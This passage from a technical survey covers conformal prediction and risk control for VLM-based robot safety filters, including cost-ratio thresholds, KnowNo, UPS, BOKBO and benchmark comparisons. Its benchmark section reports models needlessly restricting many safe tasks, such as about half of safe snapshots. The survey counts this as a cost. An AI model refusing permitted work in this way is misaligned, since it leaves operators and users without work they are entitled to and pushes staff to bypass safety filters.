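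Shrinking a keep-out region in this way would expose the robot to real hazards. The method makes more sense for the region marked as safe floor, where a false positive is a wet patch included by mistake. Trimming the edges of the safe floor has the same effect as dilating everything around it. But if the model fails to detect a puddle in the middle of the floor, trimming from the edges removes most of the usable floor before it reaches the puddle.

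An engineer might also want to limit the share of a keep-out region that is actually dry. Ordinary CRC doesn't apply, because this share can rise as the region spreads over dry floor and fall again when it reaches another puddle. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves bounds for such losses. The bounds depend on how much the result changes when one calibration case is removed. With 200 independent scenes and a grid of 101 settings, the most general bound allows the expected loss to exceed the target by about 16 percentage points. Angelopoulos obtains tighter bounds for losses that behave more regularly, and applies the approach to tumour segmentation.

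Yeh and colleagues reduced false positives by including calibration in the model's training. When they applied CRC only after training, with a target miss rate of 1%, a polyp model marked up to 80% of healthy pixels as polyp. In each round of the new training, they computed the CRC threshold on half of a small batch of images and adjusted the model to produce fewer false positives at that threshold on the other half. This reduced the false-positive rate by 23–42% on average across three target miss rates, while the miss rates stayed within their targets. The method requires retraining the segmentation model and then calibrating it again on fresh scenes.

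## How should a missed hazard be weighed against a needless constraint?

A wider keep-out region or a lower threshold for "hazard" leads to fewer missed hazards and more needless constraints. Conformal prediction enforces whatever error rate the engineer picks, but to pick one she has to quantify the harm from each kind of mistake.

### The threshold that the costs imply

Let p be the probability that a scene contains a hazard, c_miss the cost of missing it, and c_spurious the cost of a needless constraint. Without a constraint, the expected cost is p × c_miss. With one, it is (1 − p) × c_spurious. The robot should therefore impose the constraint when

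p > c_spurious / (c_spurious + c_miss)

If a missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a needless constraint, the robot should apply the constraint when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore avoid a patch of floor that is 98% likely to be dry. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate.

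Elkan also warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines. A well-known loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash either way. Similarly, a detour around a real puddle takes as long as a detour around an imaginary one. c_miss should therefore be the harm from driving through the puddle minus the cost of the detour that would have prevented it. At a ratio of 100 to 1, this correction hardly matters. But if driving over a rug does only twice as much harm as a detour, the correct threshold is 50%, while using the full harm as c_miss gives 33%.

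### Small probabilities have to be right

The rule's threshold is near 1%, so a small error in the probability can reverse the decision. Suppose that 4% of the scenes to which a VLM gives a hazard probability of 0.5% really contain a hazard. The rule leaves them all unconstrained. If a missed hazard counts as a loss of 100 and a needless constraint as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 4 per scene, compared with 0.96 if the scenes were constrained. This error adds at most 3.5 percentage points to the model's expected calibration error, so a model can look well calibrated overall and still give wrong probabilities near the threshold.

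Some confidence estimates can't equal 1%. With ten repeated samples, for example, the smallest frequency above zero is 10%. Checking such small probabilities also takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the scenes in some group are hazardous, the engineer needs 299 labelled scenes from that group, none of them hazardous. If a missed hazard is 10,000 times as bad as a needless constraint, she needs about 30,000.

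For this reason, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) cautions that fixed cost thresholds don't guarantee any error rate when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Even good calibration isn't enough, because it only concerns averages, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out. If a tenth of the scenes rated 0.9% have a true probability of 9% and the rest have a probability of zero, the rating is perfectly calibrated, but the rule adds no constraint in the tenth that needed one.

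When a model's probabilities are too extreme, Elkan recommends keeping its ranking of cases and finding the threshold by experiment. The engineer tries each candidate threshold on labelled scenes and picks the one with the lowest total loss. As with a conformal threshold, the model's probabilities matter only through the order they give the scenes.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a robot passes through 1,000 scenes, of which 20 contain a hazard. Its model detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 20% of safe scenes. On average, it will catch 19.8 of the 20 hazards and impose 196 needless constraints. If a missed hazard counts 100 times as much as a needless constraint, the total loss is 216, compared with 2,000 for a robot that imposes no constraints and 980 for one that imposes them everywhere. A person watching the robot might still conclude that the model is useless,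 because only about 9% of its alarms are real.

A higher threshold might catch 90% of hazards with false alarms in only 2% of safe scenes. The total loss is then about 220, almost the same as before, but 48% of the alarms are real. With these weights, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 9.8 needless constraints, which is worthwhile only if the detection rate rises by at least 0.49 points. The engineer can use this ratio to choose α, lowering the threshold until the extra detections no longer outweigh the extra false alarms.

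The exchange rate and p both depend on how common hazards are. Engineers often test models on sets where half the scenes are hazardous. Elkan derives a correction to p for a different hazard rate. The engineer multiplies the model's odds, p/(1 − p), by the odds of a hazard in the building and divides by the odds in the test set. A probability of 30% that was correct for a half-hazardous test set becomes 0.87% in a building where 2% of scenes are hazardous, which is below the 1% threshold. The correction assumes that hazardous scenes look the same in the building as in the test set, and that safe scenes do too.

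### What a needless constraint costs

A needless constraint can force a detour, end a delivery or leave the filter with no permitted action, and the harm depends on where it happens. Stopping in the middle of a wide corridor is a nuisance, but stopping in a doorway can block a hospital bed, and swerving around a puddle that isn't there can take the robot into someone's path. If stopping in the doorway is ten times as bad as an ordinary detour, the threshold there rises from 1% to about 9%.

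False alarms also affect staff, who may start overriding the filter without looking if they repeatedly have to free a stranded robot. Alarm designers usually set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how the resulting false alarms can make operators respond more slowly and less often. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of hospital alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off.

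The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that, in an experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies had found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. None of these studies involved supervising a robot, but even a modest effect of false alarms on compliance would matter. If staff dismissed one in ten of the 216 alarms at random, the robot would enter about two more hazards, at a cost of 198, and save only about 20 in needless constraints.

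### Why one threshold can't promise both

A conformal threshold computed from hazardous scenes limits missed hazards but not false alarms. To limit both, an engineer might combine them into a single loss, such as 0.9 times the uncovered share of the puddle plus 0.1 times the share of dry floor closed off. Suppose that with no margin, 40% of the puddle is uncovered and no dry floor is closed, so the loss is 0.36. With a half-metre margin, the shares are 5% and 30%, and the loss falls to 0.075. With a two-metre margin, the closed region covers the whole puddle and all the dry floor, and the loss rises to 0.10.

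Conformal risk control doesn't cover a loss that falls and then rises again, and Angelopoulos notes that it can fail arbitrarily badly on such a loss. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse an artificial case where every setting but the last is too risky and the settings' results are independent. Suppose an engineer has 100 scenes, a target error rate of 10%, and 1,000 of these risky settings, each with a true error rate of 20%. A given setting passes by luck only 0.23% of the time, but at least one passes 90% of the time. The method picks the first setting that passes, so the expected error is about 18%.

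In practice, neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so fewer pass by luck. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with 100 settings and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 scenes and 1.8 points with 10,000. But they assume that the last setting meets the target. In the corridor, the last setting closes off the whole floor and gives a loss of 0.10, so even this weaker guarantee doesn't apply to a target of 0.05.

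### Certifying limits on both errors

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) instead tests each setting separately, as Quach and colleagues did for their sampling rule. With two limits, the engineer computes a p-value for each, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at that limit. An acceptable threshold has to meet both limits, so she certifies it if the larger p-value is small enough.

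Suppose she will tolerate misses on 5% of hazards and false alarms in 25% of safe scenes, and accepts a 10% chance of certifying a bad threshold. She tests a threshold on 200 hazardous and 400 safe scenes, and it misses five hazards and raises 80 false alarms. The p-values are 6.2% for the misses and about 1% for the false alarms. The larger is below 10%, so the threshold passes if it is the only one she tests.

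If she tests twenty thresholds, the simplest correction divides the 10% by twenty, and a threshold can then miss at most two of the 200 hazards and still pass. She can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests beforehand and stopping at the first failure. She should use separate scenes to find a promising order, and should not start with the most cautious threshold, because it would fail the limit on false alarms and end the testing. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) develops the method further for several limits at once.

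If the scenes are independent draws from one distribution, there is at least a 90% probability that every threshold she certifies meets both limits. She can therefore choose any of them, even using the same data, for example to get the fewest false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of small photographs that also had to flag unfamiliar images. It could wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar images and omit the true label from at most 1% of its prediction sets. With 8,000 calibration images and an allowed failure rate of 10%, their most efficient version broke a limit in about 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as intended.

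When no threshold passes, the method returns none. The model may be unable to meet both limits, as with the driving monitor of Marques and colleagues, which raised alarms on about half of safe paths. Or there may be too few scenes to show that the model meets them. In this example, a model tested on fewer than 45 hazards could not pass the 5% limit even if it missed none.

If more data doesn't help, the engineer needs a better score. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* examines why two small models raised so many false alarms about workers near excavators. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations distinguished near workers from distant ones, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91. But the presence of a worker affected the models' hazard scores 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as the worker's distance did. Making Qwen2.5-VL's decision depend on the distance it encoded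 raised the share of safe scenes it passed from 36% to 58%, without reducing the share of dangerous scenes it caught. Adjusting only the threshold produced a smaller improvement.

### Hazards of different severity

If a single ratio sets the penalty for a missed hazard relative to a needless constraint, missing a wet floor counts as much as missing an open hatch. The engineer can instead weight each miss by its severity and bound the average weighted loss. Suppose that 95% of hazards are wet floors with a weight of 0.1 and 5% are open hatches with a weight of 1. A robot that avoids every wet floor but drives into every hatch has an average loss of 0.05, so it meets a target of 0.05. Averaging lets success with wet floors offset missed hatches, which is unacceptable.

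A designer can set a separate error rate for each type of hazard, allowing fewer misses where a miss would be more serious. She might allow 1% for hatches, 5% for wet floors and 20% for expensive rugs, computing each threshold from calibration cases of that type. This requires at least 99 hatch cases, 19 wet-floor cases and 4 rug cases.

Industrial safety standards include severity scales, but these can't be used directly as weights for missed hazards and needless constraints. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a scale from ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, to label instructions for household robots. Experts rated the severity and likelihood of harm from 1 to 5, and an instruction counted as unsafe if the product was at least 9. An outcome with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood scores 5, so it doesn't meet the threshold, and neither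 does a trivial harm that is almost certain. *GuardianBench* discarded such cases to keep its labels clear. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a robot using the same threshold would ignore fatal accidents that are unlikely.

### How current models err

Uncalibrated models differ widely in how they balance missed hazards against needless constraints. *EmbodiSafety* measures this balance on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places. Of these, 1,092 are snapshots, with one image and an instruction, and 540 are trajectories, with two to eight images of a task in progress. For a snapshot, the model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, or carry out the task under explicit constraints. For a trajectory, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. It must then name the risk and propose a next step.

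A video generator produced the images because staging many of the hazards would have been dangerous. Five experts and GPT-6 Astra separately checked 1,697 proposed reference answers and agreed that 1,545 were correct. The experts re-examined the other 152, keeping 16, revising 71 and removing 65. Three other experts then labelled 320 of the remaining tasks without seeing the reference answers. Their majority vote matched the reference answer for 94.0% of snapshots and 91.7% of trajectories.

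Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, with a correct choice, risk and next step on 56.1% of snapshots and 61.5% of trajectories. The table shows how often several models erred in each direction on snapshots. "Wrongly proceeded" is the share of cases needing a refusal, a question or a constraint in which the model went ahead without one. "Wrongly restricted" is the share of safe cases in which the model did not go ahead. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 scenes with 20 hazards, counting each needless restriction as 1 and each miss as 100 in one column and 10 in the other.

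| Model | Wrongly proceeded | Wrongly restricted | Cost at 100 to 1 | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 574 | 491 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 539 | 422 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 1.9% | 1,313 | 148 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 66.1% | 1.5% | 1,337 | 147 |
| RoboBrain2.0-3B | 1.1% | 96.2% | 965 | 945 |
| Always proceed | 100% | 0% | 2,000 | 200 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower weighted error than Qwen3.5-4B only if a miss is at least 39 times as bad as a needless restriction. At 10 to 1, its weighted error is higher than that of a robot with no safety check. These comparisons are rough because the benchmark's cases include harmful requests and unclear instructions as well as physical hazards. Doubtful reference labels probably don't explain the high rate of needless restriction, because the experts who relabelled snapshots accepted an alternative to proceeding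 in only 4% of the safe ones they saw.

Several small models err toward proceeding, but RoboBrain2.0-3B restricts almost everything, so size alone doesn't predict which way a model errs. Training can also reverse that tendency. After fine-tuning on about 40,000 examples, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly proceeded in none of the trajectories that needed intervention, down from 23.2%, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe ones, up from 47.4%. The restriction rates are imprecise because there were only 57 safe trajectories.

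A restriction doesn't always protect against the hazard. In trajectories that called for constraints, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to propose adequate handling in 20.2% of the cases where it chose the right response and named the right risk. The scoring required only half of the reference constraints, so some passing answers would still leave a hazard uncovered. *SAVeS* (2026) describes a model that refused a task in a scene with a laundry pod because of the wrong hazard. For a safety filter, that would be both a spurious constraint and a missed hazard, but a count of refusals would record it as a success.

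Lu and colleagues found the opposite tendency in larger models. Their benchmark pairs each image with a safe and an unsafe instruction, such as lighting a candle on a coffee table or on a windowsill near curtains. On average, 13 models recognised 30.1% of the unsafe instructions and accepted 88.1% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 31.9% and accepted 94.4%. Unlike in *EmbodiSafety*, the models were older, the danger could be recognised only by combining the image with the instruction, and the only possible verdicts were "safe" and "unsafe". Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model known for caution will be cautious about the hazards in her building.

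### Who should set the cost ratio?

An engineer who uses a model's answers unchanged accepts a trade-off between missed hazards and needless constraints that nobody chose for her building. Stating that trade-off as a ratio at least lets others challenge it. If a detour takes 30 seconds, a ratio of 100 to 1 equates driving through a wet patch with 50 minutes of delay. If one in a thousand such drives injures someone, the same ratio equates an injury with about 833 hours of delay. Hospital staff can judge whether that is acceptable more easily than they can judge a threshold of 1%.

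Missed hazards and needless constraints often harm different people. Needless constraints delay the operator's deliveries, while patients and visitors may slip on water the robot has spread when it misses a hazard. An operator who alone decides how much weight to give missed hazards relative to needless constraints has a reason to give them too little. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits may give them so much that staff switch the filter off.

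*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) leaves such choices to the provider of a language model. The provider sets a budget for the cost of each intervention, such as withholding an answer or generating a new one, and the method minimises the cost of the answers it lets through. On a robot, such budgets would cap the cost of stops and detours but would not limit missed hazards.

For safety, it makes more sense to limit the miss rate and then minimize delays than the other way round. A hospital's safety officer or a regulator could consult the people who use the corridors and then set the highest acceptable miss rate for each type of hazard. The operator could then choose whichever threshold certified by Learn then Test causes the fewest delays. If no threshold passes, the operator would have to improve the model, collect more scenes or keep the robot out of that corridor, and could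 not relax the limit unless whoever set it agreed.

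## When should the robot ask a person, and when should it simply be cautious?

For a chosen error rate, conformal prediction gives the robot a set of possible answers, which it must turn into one action. Suppose a robot arm must carry a mug across a desk with an open laptop on it. Its VLM judges whether the mug is empty or full, and only a full mug has to stay out of the space above the laptop. The engineer has also added the option "none of the above".

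If the calibrated set contains only "empty", the arm takes the direct route over the laptop. If it contains only "full", the safety filter blocks the space above the laptop, so the arm goes around it. If it contains both, the robot can ask someone or treat the mug as full, which is safe either way. If it contains only "none of the above", perhaps because the object is a lit candle, the filter has no constraint to enforce, so the robot should stop or hand control to a person. It should do the same if no answer reaches the threshold and the set has nothing in it.

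For larger sets, the robot can be cautious by enforcing every constraint that any answer in the set implies, as CoSMO does with its sets of obstacle labels. This keeps the coverage guarantee without human help, but only if every answer corresponds to a constraint. If the set includes "empty" and "none of the above", the robot has to ask a person or stop.

### What a question costs and what it saves

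Suppose going around the laptop takes 5 seconds longer than going over it, while a question takes 20 seconds to answer and interrupts someone's work. Even a perfect answer can save only 5 seconds, so the arm should go around, however unsure the model is. If a lamp blocks the way around, caution means leaving the mug where it is, and asking may let the arm finish the task.

The robot should ask when the loss from being cautious, multiplied by the chance that the answer will permit the direct route, exceeds the burden of the question. Suppose leaving the mug is as bad as a 60-second delay, and a question takes 20 seconds and interrupts someone. If the mug is empty half the time, asking saves 30 seconds on average, so it is worthwhile if the interruption is equivalent to less than 10 seconds of delay. If only one mug in five is empty, asking saves 12 seconds on average, which is less than the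 question takes, so the robot should leave the mug alone. People seem to make a similar trade-off. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people tended to ask for clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss from acting at once.

The robot may also be able to find the answer itself. An arm that has lifted the mug can feel its weight, which a camera can't see. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated an arm dropping objects because its grip was too weak, the object too heavy or the surface too slippery. Their best image classifier identified the cause 55% of the time, while a classifier using force and gripper readings was right 99% of the time.

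They then assign penalties for a robot that must pick a repair after a failure. The penalty is 1 for a correct repair and 11 for a wrong one, and asking a question adds 3. The simulated person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, its average penalty is 11 − 10p if it acts and 6 − 1.5p if it asks, so it should ask when p is below about 0.59. If the penalty for a question rises to 10, it should never ask.

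None of the six open VLMs that Pathak and Krishna tested adjusted how often it asked to suit the cost of a question. Qwen2.5-VL always asked, whatever the cost, and Llama 3.2 asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the cost was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence. Once a question cost 6 or more, the best policy for four of the six models was to read the force data, at a cost of 0.5, before choosing a repair.

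### KnowNo: asking whenever several options remain

The rule of asking a person whenever the prediction set has more than one member comes from KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023). In one example, a robot facing a plastic bowl and a metal one receives the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave". A language model reads a text description of the scene and writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".

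The model then receives the list as a multiple-choice question, and the program reads the probability of each letter. Scoring single letters avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to get lower probabilities just because they have more words. The program then removes the options whose probability falls below the conformal threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one, supplies the missing action if E is right, or halts the robot if the right option isn't there.

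Labelling the 400 scenarios in each calibration set with the correct step took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. In simulation, the robot rearranged bowls and blocks following instructions that were vague about the object ("receptacle"), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). With a target of 85% and 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than any alternative.

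The main comparison was with Simple Set, which adds options until their probabilities sum to the target, like the uncalibrated label sets that Sundarsingh and colleagues tested. At equal success rates, KnowNo needed less help, by as much as 24% in the more ambiguous simulated settings. For the tests on real robots, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did, so that they could compare the amount of help directly. The target was 75% for sorting toy food and 85% for the kitchen tasks.

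| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced the share of steps with a question by 14 percentage points in both tasks, and Ren and colleagues report an overall reduction in help of 10–24%. In the sorting task, however, someone still had to be available for nearly every trial, because the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials, compared with 100% for Simple Set.

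Another alternative, the ensemble, queried the model with 20 different prompts and counted how often it chose each option. It did well when the target was modest, but it took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios, none of the 20 prompts led the model to choose the right option. The ensemble then gave that option a probability of zero, so its success rate stopped rising even when the robot asked for help more often.

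In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks against a target of 85%, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and the robot sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. The guarantee of task success assumes that the text description includes every relevant object, that the robot can execute any step it selects, and that the person answers truthfully. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the model may classify the instruction as unambiguous, and the robot won't ask.

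### Telling an ambiguous instruction from an incapable robot

Several later systems keep KnowNo's rule but try to ask fewer questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), the model writes an explanation of the options before conformal prediction narrows them down. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of robots. If one robot's set has several actions, the team first plans again in a different order and asks a person only if that doesn't resolve the ambiguity. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, then calibrates it in the usual way.

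*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) made a larger change by dropping the assumption that the robot can carry out any step it selects. Its system, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), distinguishes between cases where the instruction is ambiguous and cases where the robot lacks the skill to follow it. If the robot doesn't know whether a person means the left or right hole, it can ask, but the answer won't help if its arm can't reach either one.

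UPS starts with a control policy trained on human demonstrations. The policy samples ten sequences of actions, and a world model, a network that predicts future camera images, works out what each would do. One VLM describes each predicted outcome in words. Another receives the descriptions, along with "none of the above", and estimates how likely each option is to be what the user wants. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set, which determines the next step:

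- If the set contains one action, the robot executes it.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the arm and corrects its movement. The corrections then train a small additional network that adjusts the policy's actions.

The probabilities need some care. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten samples put it in the right-hand hole. A VLM asked to pick an option directly will choose that hole with high confidence and ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. UPS therefore asks the VLM for the user's possible intentions and their probabilities, then for the probability of each option under each intention:

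P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention)

If the VLM assigns a 20% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" also gets about 20%, because no sample reaches the left-hand hole. Both options may then pass the threshold, in which case the robot asks before it moves.

Yuan and colleagues also designed UPS to guarantee that the set contains every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo guarantees only that it contains at least one. UPS does this by scoring each calibration case on its least probable correct option. A robot that selects constraints needs the UPS guarantee because it has to enforce every true constraint in the scene.

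The calibration set had 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, and the test set had 40 others, with a target of 85%. The tasks were placing a cup in one of two bins, inserting a block into one of two holes and, in simulation, fitting a nut onto a peg. The intention-based probabilities gave the best balance between coverage and questions. When the VLM used step-by-step reasoning instead, the robot often asked in nearly every case, including those with clear instructions.

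In the cup task, the unaided policy succeeded on 35% of the 20 ambiguous instructions. An uncalibrated VLM that chose among the samples raised this to 50%, but picked a failing action in 40% of cases. UPS succeeded in 65%, picked a failing action in 10%, and correctly called for help in the other 25%. After training on the corrections, it succeeded in 80%, but it no longer called for help, and failing actions rose from two of the 20 trials to four. This increase could be chance, but it would be worth watching for in a robot that keeps learning.

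People also intervened less often. In the cup task, they intervened in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when the robot called for help because an ensemble of policies disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step, which probably understates how much the questions interrupted people.

The guarantee assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are complete. The second assumption is hard to meet for hazards. For example, "The robot puts the mug on the shelf" may be accurate but omit that the mug passes above the laptop.

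### Declining to act, or turning back

UPS calls a person when no sampled action would do what the user wants. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where every sampled action is unsafe. Many robots now sample several candidate actions and execute the one that a scoring program rates highest, even if all of them are dangerous. BOKBO adds the option of executing none of them.

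A small neural network uses camera images, the arm's position and the chosen action to estimate the risk that the action will exceed a force limit. The robot executes the action only if the estimate is at or below a calibrated threshold. Picking the best of several candidate actions could invalidate the calibration, because an action selected for its good score is not typical of all the candidates. Singh and colleagues therefore treat each decision as one calibration case that includes the image, the instruction, all the candidates, the selected action and the outcome. New decisions go through the same selection process, so they are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The network's training data must come from decisions not used for calibration.

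In simulated pick-and-place tasks with a 5% target, the share of executed actions that broke the force limit fell from 8.6% to 3.1%, and the robot executed 80% of its decisions. A threshold chosen on held-out data, without any guarantee, did almost as well at 3.4%, but its results varied more across random data splits.

The theorem in *BOKBO* states that at most 5% of executed actions will break the limit. However, the calibration rule bounds the share of all decisions in which the robot executes an action that breaks the limit. With a 5% bound on that share, violations could make up 6.25% of executed actions if the robot acts on 80% of decisions, and 25% if it acts on only 20%. In the main experiment, the theorem's stronger bound held on 86% of random splits.

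Singh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the candidates could serve as the warning signal. They had produced the candidates by adding random noise to one action, and disagreement correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise but hardly at all with violations. An engineer who wants the robot to ask when its samples disagree should first check that the disagreement comes from the model. BOKBO does not specify what the robot does after it declines to act. A real robot would need a fallback controller to take over, and all the experiments so far have been in simulation.

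One possible fallback is to go back and try another way, as in *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The robot searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed. At each stop, it proposes several moves that its depth camera shows to be free of collisions, and a VLM rates how promising each one is. The prediction set contains every move rated above a calibrated threshold. The robot takes the best-rated untried move from the set, or returns to an earlier position if the set is empty.

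Chen and colleagues calibrated on 500 simulated searches. They based each search's score on the lowest-rated move along the best route found to the object, so a route passes the threshold only if all its moves do. With an allowed error rate of 30%, the robot found the object in 86% of 200 new simulated searches, compared with 81% without calibration, and travelled 29 metres on average instead of 35. In two real apartments, with an allowed error rate of 45%, it succeeded in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 16 of 24.

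The guarantee is that some successful route remains among the permitted moves. The robot is guaranteed to find the object only if it also executes its moves reliably and has enough time to backtrack through every permitted alternative. It can learn by trying because a wrong turn adds only a few metres to its route. A robot arm can't undo tipping coffee onto a laptop, so it needs the answer about such hazards before it moves.

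### Calibrated plans and calibrated constraints

Most of these systems calibrate what the robot should do, and only a few calibrate what it must avoid. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), for example, calibrates the translation of instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. One of the few that calibrate what to avoid is *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026), in which a VLM predicts events such as a fixture falling over. Conformal prediction enlarges the predicted positions to allow for error, and a safety filter keeps the robot away from the enlarged areas.

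| System | What it calibrates | What the robot does when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo (Ren and colleagues) | Next step of a plan | Asks |
| *ConformalNL2LTL* | Translation of an instruction | Asks |
| UPS (Yuan and colleagues) | Match between actions and instruction | Asks or hands over |
| BOKBO (Singh and colleagues) | Risk of the chosen action | Does not act |
| CPNav (Chen and colleagues) | Moves in a search | Tries the best, then turns back |
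| CoSMO | Labels of obstacles | Keeps the widest clearance |
| *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim and colleagues) | Future positions of objects | Avoids the enlarged region |

A robot can carry out a correct plan dangerously. "Put the mug on the shelf" is the right next step whether the mug is empty or full, so KnowNo's prediction set might contain only that step, and the robot would proceed without asking. KnowNo's 95% guarantee would hold even if the arm carried hot coffee over the laptop every time. To bound how often hazards are missed, the engineer has to build the prediction set from constraints instead of plans, as CoSMO does. She could do the same with the rules that the VLM of Ravichandran and colleagues writes. The filter can enforce all the constraints in the set at once, whereas a robot with two plans in its set can follow only one.

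### When the person gives the wrong answer

KnowNo's proof treats the person as infallible. Suppose instead that, when the set contains the right answer and the robot asks, the person picks a wrong one with probability e. Let h be the share of scenes where the robot asks with the right answer in the set. The robot then fails if the set omits the right answer, which happens at most a share α of the time, or if the person picks wrongly, which happens in a share h × e of scenes. Therefore

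P(right action) ≥ 1 − α − h × e

With a miscoverage rate of α = 5%, a robot that asks in h = 60% of scenes, and a person who answers wrongly e = 5% of the time, the guarantee drops from 95% to 92%. If the robot asks in every scene, the exact figure at 95% coverage is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The engineer can try to compensate by calibrating for α = 2%, but the prediction sets then grow and the robot asks more often. If h rises to 80%, human error takes up 4 of the 5 percentage points of allowed failure, and α has to fall to 1%. With e = 10% and h above 50%, no calibration can restore the 95% guarantee.

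The value of e also depends on the options the person sees. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, in which an expert is right 60% of the time when choosing between the second and third. Conformal prediction adds answers in order of the model's confidence, so it can't offer those two without the first. The best set it can offer contains all three, and the expert is then right only 49% of the time. A set with good coverage can therefore be a poor set to show a person if it includes an option that people easily mistake for the right one.

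After asking, the robot has to interpret the reply correctly. In Pathak and Krishna's experiments, the four models tested on this chose the right repair 70–81% of the time after asking, close to the simulated person's reliability of 80%. But the replies used nearly the same words as the list of options. When Pathak and Krishna rephrased the replies as ordinary remarks, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%, while two other models' accuracy stayed about the same. One model interpreted "only half of it is visible" to mean that the instruction had used the wrong name for the object. With the mug, a reply of "it's fine" could mean that the mug is empty or only that the robot may carry on.

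A wrong answer is dangerous only if the person calls a full mug empty, so e in the bound can be the rate of that error alone. If they call an empty mug full, the arm takes a needless detour. The robot can reduce e further by accepting "full" immediately but checking "empty" against the weight in its gripper. If the reply is vague, the robot can keep the strict constraint, which takes longer but preserves the guarantee.

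### When there are too many questions

A coverage target limits how often the set may omit the right answer, but not how often the set has several members. If the camera can't see into the mug, the set will nearly always contain both "empty" and "full", so coverage is high but the robot asks about nearly every mug. When Ren and colleagues replaced KnowNo's language model with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, the share of right plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

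Weaker confidence estimates also make the system ask for help more often. In one experiment in *ConformalNL2LTL*, halving the number of queries used to estimate the model's confidence raised the share of formulas that needed a person's help from 30% to 58%. The system still met its 95% target, with 95.15% of translations correct.

Some researchers measure success by both accuracy and the number of questions the robot asks. *PACT* (2026) divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.90/1.5 = 0.60, while one that is right 75% of the time and never asks scores 0.75. This score may suit a robot that fetches tools, but a ruined laptop lowers it about as much as one extra question does.

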